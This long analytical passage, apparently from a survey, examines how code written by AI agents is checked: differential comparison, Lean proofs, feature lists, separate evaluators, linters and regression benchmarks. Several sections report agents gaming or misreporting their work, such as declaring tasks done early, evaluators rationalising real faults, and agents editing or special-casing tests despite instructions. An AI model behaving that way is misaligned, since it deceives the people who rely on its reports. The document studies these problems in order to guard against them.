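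An ordinary test with a single ordinary request would have found at least one flaw on Hacktron's list. vinext skipped the developer's login check for all addresses beginning with `/api`, whereas Next.js runs it on every address by default. Hacktron's general explanation, that functional tests check what a program should do while security flaws lie in cases nobody thought to test, doesn't fit this flaw.

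Next.js could have served as an oracle for all four flaws. Cloudflare could have built the same website with both frameworks, sent both the same requests and compared the responses. But it would have needed requests that triggered the flaws, such as simultaneous requests from two users or a request for an address encoded twice. Replaying ordinary traffic from one user at a time would have found the `/api` difference and probably none of the others.

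### LibJS: identical output at each stage

LibJS is the JavaScript engine of Ladybird, a web browser written from scratch. In *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, Ladybird's founder, Kling (2026), explains how he ported part of LibJS from C++ to Rust with Claude Code and Codex. The port has about 25,000 lines and took about two weeks. Kling decided what to port and in what order, gave the agents hundreds of small instructions, and then had different models look for mistakes. Because he directed the agents so closely, the port is weaker evidence about unattended agents than Bun's, but its check against the original would work equally well for them.

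The ported part translates JavaScript into bytecode, simple instructions that the rest of the engine carries out. A parser first turns the source code into a syntax tree, which records its structure, and a generator turns the tree into bytecode. The check compares both results:

1. The old C++ code and the new Rust code receive the same JavaScript.
2. Each builds a syntax tree, and the two trees must match.
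3. Each generates bytecode, and the two results must match byte for byte.
4. Any difference counts as a fault in the port, even if both versions would give the same answer when run.

Because the last two steps are strict, one comparison can replace many tests. Suppose a web page has a function that shows a warning only in December. A test that runs the page in February never reaches the warning, so it can't detect that the new parser misread that line. The function's bytecode contains both cases, so a comparison finds the mistake in any month. If the bytecode is identical, the rest of the engine, which stayed in C++, will run it the same way on any date and with any data.

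Comparing bytecode also catches a translation that gives the right answer more slowly, a problem that comparing query results had missed in the SQLite built with Claude's C compiler. But such a comparison is possible only if the new version copies the old one's internal choices. Kling had the Rust code imitate details such as how the C++ version assigns registers, the numbered slots that hold temporary values. He concedes that the result reads like translated C++. Carlini's agents used GCC to locate faults, but their compiler had its own design, so its machine code need not match GCC's. Vinext likewise has its own design, so its internals need not match those of Next.js.

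Kling reports no regressions in 52,898 tests from Test262, the standard test suite for JavaScript, or in 12,461 of Ladybird's own tests. LibJS may still have failed some of these tests both before and after the port. He also tested the port on ordinary websites, browsing in a lockstep mode that ran both versions on every script and compared their output.

Kling's statement that every syntax tree is identical can apply only to the JavaScript he compared. A rare construction that is absent from both test suites and from the websites he visited could still produce a different tree. He also checked speed and found no slowdown on the benchmarks Ladybird tracks. By the end of February, the Rust version was on by default on all platforms, according to Ladybird (2026).

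### Why identical output preserves old bugs

If the C++ parser parses some JavaScript incorrectly, the Rust parser has to parse it incorrectly in the same way. An agent that noticed the bug and fixed it would fail the check, which is a false reject by the JavaScript standard. Kling accepts this openly, ranking compatibility with the C++ version first and correctness "a close second".

This order makes sense for a port. While the two versions have to match, nobody needs to decide whether a difference is an improvement or a mistake, and agents can't excuse a mistake by calling it an improvement. The developers can fix old bugs later, in separate changes, but they will then lose the comparison that protected the port. Kling plans to simplify the Rust code once the team is ready to retire the C++ version, and simpler code may well produce different bytecode. From that point, the developers will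 have to rely on Test262 and Ladybird's own tests to catch regressions.

A rewrite that is checked less strictly against the original can avoid more of the original's faults. In May 2026, Vercel disclosed several new security flaws in Next.js, and Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) states that the latest version of vinext had none of them. vinext had missed some of the protections that Next.js gained from earlier attacks, but it had also avoided some mistakes in Next.js that had not yet been discovered.

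The C version of zlib had old bugs too. The list in zlib's *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library* includes one, in versions 1.2.8 to 1.3.2, that could write up to 8 megabytes past the end of a 32-kilobyte block of memory. Triggering it took an invalid input and an unusual sequence of calls, so comparing a rewrite's output with the original's on ordinary files would not have revealed it.

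### zlib: a theorem about every input

Lean lets programmers write a program and prove statements about it in the same language. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) describes how de Moura's colleague Kim Morrison had Claude convert zlib to Lean with little guidance. De Moura is Lean's chief architect, and he also argues in the essay that the world's basic software should be rebuilt in Lean.

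Claude first wrote a readable version of the compression format, which then passed zlib's existing tests. Next, it proved properties of the code. In February, a faster version with a proof that it matched the readable one was still in progress. The main theorem, in simplified form, is:

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data, for all data under 1 GiB and every level

The level sets how hard the program tries to compress the data. De Moura says the 1 GiB limit came from how Claude built the proof. In *Lean* (2026), a talk from March, he describes the code as proved "for every possible input", which the February theorem doesn't quite support. Slides from Lean (2026) in June give a newer version of the theorem, which covers all data up to a maximum output size set by the caller.

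To prove the theorem, Claude writes a series of steps, and Lean shows after each one what remains to be proved. De Moura considers this better feedback for a model than a bare pass or fail. A small program called the kernel then checks every step of the finished proof. If the kernel accepts it, the theorem follows from the definitions of the two functions and the rules of logic, regardless of who wrote the proof or how many attempts it took. Only the kernel needs to be trusted for this check, and other programmers have written independent kernels that can check the same proof.

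Repeated attempts therefore don't make a proof less reliable, as they do a passing test. In the earlier formula, the false-accept rate for the stated theorem is zero if the kernel is sound, however rarely the model succeeds. Proofs also catch regressions, because a later change that breaks the property also breaks the proof. Harmless changes can break a proof too, and someone then has to repair it.

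An agent that could choose its own theorem could choose one that is easy to satisfy, so De Moura's conclusion that "a proof cannot be gamed" is true of the proof but not of the theorem. Two functions that return their data unchanged satisfy the round trip, as in the small example. The round trip alone also doesn't establish that other programs can read the compressed data or that the data gets any smaller. Evidence of compatibility comes from zlib's existing tests, which use particular files. De Moura writes that passing them confirmed that the two versions behave the same, but they can confirm this only for the cases they contain.

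A more detailed theorem would need a formal description of the format, which could itself be wrong. Senjak (2018) wrote such a description by hand, in the proof language Coq, for Deflate, the compression format zlib uses. No proof could show that the description matched the published standard, so Senjak tested it on a collection of real files.

### What sample tests add to a proof

ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) gives an independent example, inspired by the Lean version of zlib, in which tests and a theorem apply to the same function. The function is part of a decoder for Zstandard, a newer compression format. It builds a table of numbered states that the decoder moves between. Each state has a symbol to output and directions for finding the next state. The format's published standard includes three sample tables, which serve as ordinary tests.

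The theorem states that every table the function returns has the right size and gives each symbol the right number of states. It also states that every move leads to a valid state, and that for any symbol and any next state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads there. A fast decoder depends on these properties, and three samples can't establish them for all tables.

Yet a function that never returned a table would satisfy the theorem, because the theorem applies only when the function returns one. A function that shuffled the state numbers would also satisfy it, since none of the four properties depends on the order of the states, but the decoder would then output the wrong symbols. The three sample tables would expose both mistakes.

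Several language models could prove this theorem in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. ImperialViolet recalls that the engineers who verified seL4, an operating system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the code. But the models' theorem covers only one small function, and proofs about large systems may be much harder. The models also had to rewrite the function to make it easier to prove, and the finished decoder ran ten times slower than the standard Zstandard program.

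### Faults outside the proof

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how, in April 2026, a programmer used another Claude agent to attack the Lean version of zlib. He removed the theorems and documentation so that they wouldn't lead the agent to treat the code as correct and give up. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, for a total of 105,823,818 runs. They found no memory errors in the library's own code but did find two faults that the proofs didn't cover.

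One bug was in the code that opens ZIP archives. A ZIP file records the size of its contents, and the code tried to allocate that much memory without first comparing the recorded size with the size of the file. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) could therefore crash the program. The standard `unzip` program checks the recorded size first. No theorems covered the archive code, so no proof had failed.

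The more serious fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on for tasks such as reserving memory. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. It calculated this sum as a 64-bit number, which starts again from zero when it grows too large. If a file's stated size was 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the largest possible, the sum came to 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes and tried to read the whole file into them, overwriting the memory that followed.

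This fault affected every version of Lean 4 at the time. Lean's proofs assume that the runtime works, so no theorem about zlib could have revealed it. The release notes from Lean (2026) list a fix on 14 April that makes such a request cause an out-of-memory error. The archive code would still need its own check on the claimed size to handle such a file properly.

kirancodes.me calls the absence of memory errors in the library's code the remarkable result. It is good evidence that the code is safe, but weaker evidence for the proofs. Lean prevents most memory errors in ordinary programs too, including those without any theorems, and fuzzers that look for crashes and memory errors don't notice wrong output. For data within the size limit, the theorem rules out a decompressor that returns the wrong data, provided that the compiler and runtime carry out the program faithfully.

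### Which properties remain unchecked

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| vinext's tests | Expected results for the requests in the tests | Other requests, simultaneous users, unwritten security rules |
| LibJS comparison | The same bytecode as the old version for all JavaScript compared | Other JavaScript, bugs in both versions |
| zlib round trip in Lean | Recovery of the original data for every input within the size limit | Compatibility with other programs, compressed size, speed, archive code, the runtime |

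Combining the checks can close some of these gaps. A team could prove that two versions agree on every input, as Morrison's project set out to do for its faster version of zlib, instead of comparing them on a sample. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, the company's account of its own work, reports translating all 1,276 statements in a textbook from Rocq (the new name for Coq) to Lean, with proofs that each translation kept the original's meaning. A proof that the old and new versions agree would close the first gap in the LibJS row, but it would also guarantee that the new version keeps the old one's bugs.

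Some gaps are also easier to notice than others. Each Lean theorem is about specific functions, so anyone could have seen in advance that no theorem covered the archive code. But a team couldn't tell from seeing vinext's roughly 2,000 tests pass that none of them sent two requests at once.

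## Three application projects and their checks

The developers of LibJS and Bun could compare their new code with an older program. A team building a new application has no such program and may start with only a few sentences about what it wants. Anthropic, OpenAI and the security company StrongDM have each described the checks they built for agents that build new applications. Anthropic's agents stopped too early, OpenAI's copied bad patterns already in the code, and StrongDM worried that its agents would fit their work to the tests. All three companies are reporting on their own methods, and Anthropic and OpenAI also sell the models they used.

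### A list on which every feature starts as failing

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* described how Claude Opus 4.5 worked over many sessions on a short request, such as one for a clone of the claude.ai chat website. Claude often tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway, so in the next session it had to guess what it had been doing. Later in a project, Claude would start a new session, see that much of the application existed and declare the job finished.

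Ordinary tests don't prevent this second failure. If nobody has written a test for a missing feature, every test can pass without it. Anthropic therefore gave the first session a different job from the others. In that session, Claude expands the request into a list of features, writes a script for setting up the project, and starts a progress log. The list for the chat website had over 200 entries in JSON. An entry in the same format might read:

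```
{
  "category": "functional",
  "description": "User can rename a conversation",
  "steps": [
    "Open an existing conversation",
    "Change its title and press Enter",
    "Reload the page",
    "Check that the new title is still there"
  ],
  "passes": false
}
```

In each later session, Claude works on one feature at a time and should change the last field to `true` only after the steps succeed. If 140 entries are still marked `false`, Claude has a clear reason to continue. However, Claude also wrote the list, so if it left out a feature, that feature may never be built and nobody may notice.

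A `true` is only as reliable as the check behind it. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, ericfode's summary of Anthropic's post, reports that agents often marked features complete after running unit tests, which check small pieces of code, even though the user interface didn't work. The steps in the list describe what a user does, so the natural way to check them is to operate the application in a browser. In the example, reloading the page would expose a title that had changed on the screen but not in the database.

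An agent that can edit the list could also finish sooner by deleting difficult entries or weakening their steps. Anthropic's prompting guide recommends reminding Claude that it is "unacceptable to remove or edit tests". ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* reports that the JSON list was more robust than Markdown versions. Neither the reminder nor the JSON format prevents edits, and agents in *ImpossibleBench* often changed tests after being told not to.

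A course from Anthropic adds enforcement through a hook, a script that runs automatically and can block an action. The developer has Claude write a test that reproduces a bug, confirms that the test fails for the expected reason, and saves it. The hook then prevents changes to the test file while Claude fixes the bug. An agent can still special-case a test it can't edit, so the course overstates when it calls such a test proof that the bug is gone. A feature list would need a more selective hook, because its `passes` field has to remain editable.

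Premature claims of success continued. In May, Meiklejohn (2026) complained in *Babysitting the Agent* that his agent would build something, run the easy checks, take a screenshot and announce that it was done. He then had to find the broken parts one by one. This is one developer's experience, but it shows why Anthropic's list specifies actions, since a screenshot can show that a button exists but not what happens when somebody clicks it.

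### A builder and a separate evaluator

Anthropic's sequel, *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026), deals with agents that test their own work but tend to praise it even when a person can see that it is mediocre. Rajasekaran split the work between three agents. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a specification, a generator builds the application, and an evaluator tests it.

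In the first version, the generator built one feature at a time in stages called sprints. Before each sprint, it proposed what it would build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal until the two agreed. After the sprint, the evaluator clicked through the running application with Playwright, a tool for controlling a browser, and checked the database. It scored the work on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score fell below a fixed threshold, the sprint failed and the generator received a detailed list of faults.

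Agreeing on the checks before writing any code added some precise requirements to a broad specification. One sprint had 27 criteria for a game's level editor alone. But the generator proposed the tests it would have to pass, so the evaluator also had to notice when those tests were too easy.

The separate evaluator was lenient at first. Claude would find a real fault, generate arguments that it didn't matter, and approve the work. Rajasekaran checked the evaluator's logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and revised its instructions over several rounds. Making the evaluator stricter in this way was much easier than making the generator critical of its own work. The evaluator's standard therefore came from a person, even though no person approved the individual sprints.

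Anthropic gave the same one-sentence request for a retro game maker to a single agent and to the full harness, both using Opus 4.5. The single agent's application looked reasonable at first, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The harness produced a playable game, although its level contained a wall that Rajasekaran couldn't jump past. The harness run cost more than 20 times as much. The comparison doesn't show how much the evaluator contributed, because there was only one run of each and the harness also had a planner, a design guide and far more computing.

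Rajasekaran then removed parts of the harness one at a time and switched to Opus 4.6, but reports only impressions of the results, without scores. The new model didn't need sprints, so the evaluator tested the application only after the generator had finished a build. In a run that built a music production program in about four hours for $124, the evaluator still found serious gaps. Users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and after a round of repairs the record button changed its appearance but captured no sound. The evaluator was less useful for judging the music itself, because Claude can't hear.

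Rajasekaran concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost when the task is beyond what the generator can do reliably by itself. The formula for P(correct | pass) in the first section leads to the same conclusion. Suppose an evaluator lowers the false-accept rate f from 50% to 10% and rejects no correct work. If the generator gets half of its attempts right, the share of passing work that is correct rises from 67% to 91%. If it gets 98% right, the share rises only from 99.0% to 99.8%.

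An evaluator's instructions can also change the work in unintended ways. In an earlier experiment on web page design, Rajasekaran ran 5 to 15 rounds of scoring and revision. Scores generally rose, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. Telling the agents that the best designs were "museum quality" made the pages look more alike.

Some parts of a harness also become unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would wrap up its work as it approached what it believed was its context limit, so Anthropic's older harness restarted it with a cleared context. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses this case to warn that assumptions about a model become outdated. Rajasekaran dropped the resets because Opus 4.5 had largely stopped doing this. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* goes further and advises developers to replace some fixed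 rules with the model's own judgement. Its example is a rule about how many comments to write in code, which is weak grounds for letting a model decide whether its own work passes. Rajasekaran found that judgement unreliable.

### Error messages that contain the repair

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to build a product from an empty repository in five months. The product has about a million lines of code, and Codex also wrote its tests and documentation. Three engineers, later seven, directed the agents through roughly 1,500 merged pull requests. People could review these changes but didn't have to. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long, but doesn't explain how the team arrived at that figure.

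Codex copied existing patterns in the project, including poor ones. The team at first spent every Friday cleaning up, then began writing its preferences into linters, programs that inspect code without running it. The linters enforce file-size limits, naming rules and a fixed architecture. Each business area has six layers, from data types to the user interface, and the rules limit which layers can depend on which. Shared functions such as login and feature flags (switches that turn a feature on or off) must come through a single interface called Providers.

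Since the team controlled the linters, it could also write error messages that tell the agent how to repair the fault. Lopopolo gives no example, but suppose the settings page imports the feature-flag library directly. A message for a human developer might be:

```
settings/ui/page.tsx:12
Direct import of feature-flags is not allowed.
```

For an agent, the same linter could print:

```
settings/ui/page.tsx:12
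Direct import of feature-flags is not allowed.
Reason: UI code must get feature flags through Providers.
Fix: remove this import and read the flag from
settings/providers.ts. If the flag is missing, add it there.
Do not copy its value into this page or disable this rule.
Then run: npm run lint
```

A developer who works on the project every day probably knows about Providers and needs only the reminder. If not, a colleague can explain the rule once. An agent in a new session may not know the rule, and the short message forbids the import without naming an alternative. The agent could remove the error by copying the flag's current value into the page, but the page would then ignore later changes to the flag. The longer message gives the correct repair and rules out two easy workarounds.

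It also gives the agent the rule when the agent needs it. Lopopolo's team first put all its guidance in one large instruction file, which crowded out the task and soon went out of date. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to more detailed documents, and other linters check that those documents are current and properly linked. Repair instructions in error messages also save space, because the agent reads them only when it breaks a rule.

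This advice is usually compatible with the approach in Carlini's test harness for the C compiler, which printed as little as possible. He was mainly cutting output that didn't help Claude choose its next edit, and a repair instruction does help. The two methods conflict only if many files break the same rule. Printing the full instruction 300 times would fill the context window, so a linter could print it once, followed by a list of the files.

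Lopopolo reports no comparison between agents given repair instructions and agents given ordinary messages. *ImpossibleBench* offers only indirect evidence that fuller feedback helps, because it varied agents' access to whole tests, not the wording of messages. A direct experiment would give agents the same faulty projects with different messages and count how many faults they repaired without causing new ones.

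If the repair instructions in a linter message are wrong, agents will probably apply the same bad repair throughout the project, and the linter will accept it every time.

### Running the application and merging quickly

A linter can confirm that the settings page gets its flag from the right place, but not that the page works. To check that, Codex starts a separate copy of the application for each change and operates it through Chrome's developer tools. It can also search that copy's logs and query its performance measurements. If an engineer asks for the service to start in under 800 milliseconds, Codex can measure the startup time, edit the code, restart the service and measure again. For a reported bug, it can record a video of the failure and another after the fix.

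Böckeler (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, responded within a week that the measures Lopopolo describes all aim at well-organised, maintainable code, and that the account lacks any verification of the product's functionality. Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, also points out that OpenAI has an interest in persuading people that AI can maintain code. Her criticism about verification overlooks the browser checks and the performance targets, but she is right about the larger gap, because somebody still has to decide what an application should do before anyone can judge whether it works correctly. Lopopolo says that engineers turn users' feedback into acceptance criteria and validate the results, but gives no example of such a criterion and no count of the faults that reached users.

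The project also has few checks that can block a merge. Lopopolo argues that with so many agents available, correcting a mistake takes little effort and waiting holds up a lot of work, though the policy would be irresponsible for a team that produces changes slowly. When a test fails intermittently, the team often runs it again instead of delaying the change. This saves time if the test is unreliable, but it can let through a real fault that appears only sometimes. If a bug makes a test fail half the time, the chance of at least one pass in three runs is 87.5%.

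Easy correction also depends on someone noticing the fault soon and on the fault doing little harm in the meantime. Both are more likely for an internal product with hundreds of users at OpenAI than for software that controls who can access a company's systems.

### Scenarios kept outside the code

The AI team at StrongDM, a security software company, adopted rules that no human may write or read code in what it calls its software factory. According to Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026), the team began with three engineers in July 2025 and had working demonstrations by October.

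Because nobody was reading the code, the team needed a check that agents couldn't get around unnoticed. StrongDM notes that an agent can rewrite a test in the project to match faulty code, or write code that only passes the test. The team therefore writes scenarios describing what users should be able to do, and often stores them outside the code, where the agents can't see them. Willison, who saw a demonstration, compares this to hiring an outside team to test the product aggressively.

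A scenario covers a whole task from the user's point of view. For access software, one might say that when an employee leaves, a manager closes the account and the employee can no longer open any company document. A language model judges whether the result would satisfy the user. Since much of StrongDM's software itself contains AI agents, the same scenario can turn out differently each time, so the team replaced a single pass or fail with a fraction it calls satisfaction:

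satisfaction = runs that probably satisfy the user / all observed runs

Suppose the team runs 50 scenarios 20 times each, and the judge approves 960 of the 1,000 runs, so satisfaction is 96%. The 40 failures could come from 40 scenarios that each failed once, or from two scenarios that failed every time. If one of those two is closing a former employee's account, the product isn't safe to use, whatever the average. A minimum pass rate for each scenario, with a higher one for those that affect security, would distinguish the two cases.

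SpecBench's results support using held-out tests that cover whole tasks. However, StrongDM writes that its agents generate code, validate it and repeat until it converges. If that validation includes the scenarios, they no longer give independent evidence, and the team would need to reserve other scenarios for a final check.

A Stanford Law School article argues that testing works because the tester thinks differently from the programmer, and that this difference shrinks when the same model writes and evaluates the code. It also argues that the agents optimize a proxy for user satisfaction rather than satisfaction itself. Hiding the scenarios partly addresses the second objection but not the first, which applies equally to Bun's reviewing agents. Rajasekaran's experience suggests that someone has to correct a separate judge when they disagree with its verdicts.

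Willison called the rule against reading code "clear insanity" and "wildly irresponsible", because a security company has more to lose than most if the method fails. He thought the project deserved close attention for the same reason.

### Simulated copies of outside services

StrongDM's software depends on services that other companies run, which makes it hard to run thousands of tests. The services limit how many requests a customer can send, may charge for them, and may flag heavy testing as an attack. StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* describes the team's solution, working copies of Okta (a login service), Jira (a task tracker), Slack, and Google Docs, Drive and Sheets. The copies imitate how each service responds to other programs, including in unusual cases, and let the team run thousands of scenarios an hour.

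They also allow tests that would be dangerous or impossible with the real services. For example, StrongDM can make its copy of Slack fail halfway through the removal of an employee's access, which it can't do with Slack itself. StrongDM's *Techniques* adds that the test conditions are repeatable. If a scenario fails, an agent can recreate the same conditions after a fix, although an AI component in the product may still behave differently.

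Each copy becomes part of the oracle, so a mistake in it can cause false accepts and false rejects. For example, the real login service might take a minute to cancel a user's open sessions, while the copy cancels them at once. Software that assumes immediate cancellation would then pass every scenario but leave a former employee with access for that minute. Differential testing against the real service can reveal such differences if the requests are harmless. Failures that nobody can safely cause in the real service are harder to compare, though they are a main reason for building the copy.

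Stanford Law School's article raises the question of who is responsible when such a system goes wrong, since no person reviewed the code, wrote the test that approved it or built the copy it ran against. In StrongDM's description, people have a larger role because they define what the system should do, which scenarios it has to handle and which constraints matter. Someone could therefore trace a missing scenario to a human decision, but a faulty copy or a lenient verdict by the judge would be much harder to trace to anyone.

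## SWE-CI and TDAD: measuring and preventing regressions

The agents at OpenAI and StrongDM kept changing the same products for months, and any change could break something that already worked. SWE-bench hardly measures this risk, because it grades each fix separately. An agent that breaks something in one fix out of fifty would look very safe on SWE-bench, but it would very likely break something over a hundred changes to one project.

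### How small risks add up

Suppose each change has a probability b of breaking something, independently of the others. The probability that n changes cause at least one regression is then

P(regression) = 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ

With b = 2% and 100 changes, this probability is 87%. A gate that stops nine in ten harmful changes lowers b to 0.2% and the probability to 18%. But the probability rises as changes accumulate, reaching 86% after 1,000. A team whose agents make ten times as many changes therefore needs a gate that lets through a tenth of the share of harmful changes to keep the same risk.

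A gate can also block sound changes, because some tests occasionally fail when nothing is wrong, for example when a network reply arrives late. If a suite has 1,000 tests and each fails by chance once in 10,000 runs, it will block 9.5% of sound changes (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). If two of 100 changes are harmful, the gate would block both and about nine sound ones, so most of its rejections would be false alarms.

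Running a failed test a second time removes nearly all of these false alarms, since the same test would have to fail by chance twice. But, as with the reruns at OpenAI, it also makes a real intermittent fault more likely to go undetected. Running the failed test repeatedly on the old code is safer. If it sometimes fails there too, the new change probably isn't the cause, and the test needs repair.

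### SWE-CI: months of maintenance in one task

In *SWE-CI*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) at Sun Yat-sen University and Alibaba turned the histories of real Python projects into long maintenance tasks. Each task has a starting version of a project and a later target version. Agents have to change the starting version until it passes the target version's tests.

The group searched GitHub for Python projects with unit tests, more than 500 stars and at least three years of active maintenance. They looked for pairs of versions between which a project's dependencies stayed the same, so that one environment could run both. After dropping pairs whose environments didn't work or whose test results hardly differed, they kept the 100 that spanned the most time and the most commits. These come from 68 projects, and on average 233 days and 71 commits separate the two versions. According to *Runnable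 Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026), the published release now has 226 tasks.

Two agents, normally running the same model, share the work. At the start of each round, the benchmark runs the target version's tests on the current code. An "architect" agent studies the failures and writes up to five requirements, and a "programmer" agent edits the code to meet them. The cycle repeats until every test passes or 20 rounds are complete. The prompts forbid both agents from running tests, so the programmer can't find out during a round whether an edit has broken something.

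The main score, EvoScore, tracks the number of passing tests across rounds. Suppose 200 tests pass at the start and 300 pass in the target version. A round that ends with 250 passes scores 0.5, because it has closed half the gap. A round that ends with 180 passes scores −0.1, because it has lost a tenth of the original passes. EvoScore averages these values over all rounds and can give later rounds more weight.

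An average of this kind can hide regressions, since a round that fixes 30 tests and breaks 10 still counts as progress. Chen and colleagues therefore also report a zero-regression rate, the share of tasks in which no change breaks a passing test. They tested 20 models from eight companies. Most had a rate below 25%, and only two, both versions of Claude Opus, exceeded 50%.

If a model used all 20 rounds, a zero-regression rate of 25% would imply a 6.7% chance of a regression in each round, and a rate of 50% would imply a 3.4% chance. But a model that finishes in ten rounds, with a 6.7% chance of a regression in each, also gets a rate of 50%. Stronger models did tend to finish earlier, so part of their lead may come from making fewer changes rather than safer ones.

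The measure is also strict because it counts a regression even if the agents repair it in the next round, and some large redesigns may be hard to carry out without temporarily breaking something. Since the agents couldn't run tests, the rates are best read as a baseline for work without quick feedback. Chen and colleagues add that regressions became more frequent in later rounds for most models, but this was true of only 12 of the 20, which could easily be chance.

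### Mistakes that later changes inherit

The models of late 2026 do better but still break working code, even when they can run their own tests. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) of Amazon gave ten models 280 chains of 20 requests each, drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agents handled each request in a new conversation, starting from the code left by the previous one. Hidden tests checked the code after every request, but the agents never saw the results.

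Claude Opus 5.5 broke a passing test at some point in 23% of its chains, the lowest rate of the ten models, and Kimi K3 did so in 43%, the highest. The average was 35%. The formula gives 35% when n = 20 and b = 2.1%, so the 2% in the earlier example is realistic for current agents on fairly small projects.

The agents completed 95% of requests when they handled them one at a time. If failures were independent, 36% of the 20-request chains would have no failures (0.95²⁰), and the measured share was 39%. Despite this close match, the chains varied considerably in difficulty, with some too hard for every model and others easy for all of them. Some requests may also have been unfair. A language model wrote them from the hidden tests, and two models that tried each request separately, starting from the developers' code, solved only 78% between them.

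After a mistake, the next request failed about twice as often. To check whether the cause was that agents write code that is hard to extend, Cuadron and Gupta had agents continue either from agent-written code that had passed the hidden tests or from the original developers' code. The two success rates were within four percentage points of each other for every model, so the extra failures came mainly from uncaught mistakes. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) supports this with a different comparison, in which inherited test failures caused most of the extra difficulty for later agents, who almost never repaired them.

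*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict the high regression rates. Ten agents extended 73 features, each over two to ten stages. The success rate fell from 62.7% at the first stage to 28.5% for the whole feature, but among features whose new behaviour worked, only 3.3% had broken earlier behaviour.

Much of the difference probably comes from what each study counts. In the Amazon study, the broken test usually belonged to one of the agent's own earlier requests. The final regression tests in *FeatureArc* cover only behaviour that existed before the first stage. If an agent's fourth stage breaks its second, the feature as a whole doesn't work, so it is excluded from the group used to calculate the 3.3%. Still, Wang and colleagues found inherited defects in 72.9% of failed later stages, which suggests that undetected mistakes in new work do more harm than damage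 to old features does.

Larger steps are harder still. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) has 69 tasks of 5 to 15 steps, with two to four hours allowed for each step. In one task, an agent writes an interpreter for Lua 5.1 and upgrades it release by release to 5.5. Most of the verifiers retest earlier behaviour at every step. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest success rate, at 18.5%, and 38 of the tasks were not solved by any model.

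### TDAD: a map from code to tests

An agent could catch many regressions before submitting a change by running the right tests. The full suite may take too long to run after every edit, and the tests nearest the changed file can miss code that depends on that file indirectly. *TDAD* (Test-Driven Agentic Development; Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) describes a tool that identifies which tests a change might affect.

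Suppose an agent edits `parse_date` in `dates.py`. The tests in `test_dates.py` check that file directly, while those in `test_billing.py` check an invoice-writing function that calls `parse_date`. TDAD can find both connections from the source code, without running the program. It records which functions call which, which files import which, and which classes inherit from which. It matches tests to code mainly by name, so `test_dates.py` goes with `dates.py`, and uses the folder structure where names are ambiguous.

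The tool then scores each test by how closely it is connected to the changed code:

score = 0.7 × weight of the connection + 0.3 × confidence in the link

TDAD gives a direct test a weight of 0.965, a test that reaches the code through a short chain of calls 0.658, and a test connected only by an import 0.485. The researchers estimated these weights, then refined them through automated trials. By default, TDAD selects at most 50 tests.

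The agent receives a plain text file that pairs source files with test files, and 20 lines of instructions to fix the bug, search the text file for related tests, run them and fix any failures. It never sees the scores or the underlying graph.

### What the regression rates show

Alonso and colleagues tested the idea on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small open model that they ran in compressed form on consumer hardware. They compared a plain agent, one told to write tests before code, and one that also had the map. The regression figures cover the benchmark's pass-to-pass tests.

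| Setup | Tasks solved | Patches submitted | Tests broken | Share of tests broken | Share of patches that broke a test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain agent | 31 | 86 | 562 of 9,245 | 6.08% | 30.2% |
| Test-first instructions | 31 | 75 | 799 of 8,040 | 9.94% | 33.3% |
| With the map | 29 | 74 | 155 of 8,536 | 1.82% | 33.3% |

The map cut the share of broken tests by 70%, but patches that broke at least one test were no less common. Alonso and colleagues prefer the first measure because breaking 322 tests is worse than breaking one. That is reasonable, but it means a few patches can determine the result. In two tasks from Astropy, an astronomy library, the plain agent broke every test, 322 in one and 80 in the other. With the map, the agent broke 12 tests in the first task and submitted no patch in the second. Those two tasks account for 390 of the 407 failures the map appears to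 have prevented.

The poor result for test-first instructions is just as fragile, since four patches caused 683 of the 799 failures. Without the five tasks that the researchers list as having severe regressions, the test-first agent broke 112 tests, the agent with the map broke 143 and the plain agent broke 156. The experiment gives some evidence that a map prevents severe regressions, but little that it makes regressions less frequent.

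When a patch breaks every test at once, the program has probably stopped loading, and running almost any test would reveal that. The benefit may therefore have come from running tests at all, rather than from choosing the relevant ones. An agent given a list of randomly chosen tests would be a useful comparison, but the study doesn't report one.

Alonso and colleagues suggest that the agent with the map submitted fewer patches because it withheld them when the map showed a risk, but the test-first agent, which had no map, submitted nothing almost as often. A second trial used 25 tasks, a different small model and a different harness. The agent solved eight tasks with the map and six without it. Neither setup caused any regressions, so the trial can't confirm the main result.

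### Why general instructions might do worse

The researchers offer two reasons why test-first instructions may harm small models. The instructions took up space in a context window of 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), leaving less room for the project's code. The agent also attempted more ambitious fixes that touched more files, without knowing which tests covered those files.

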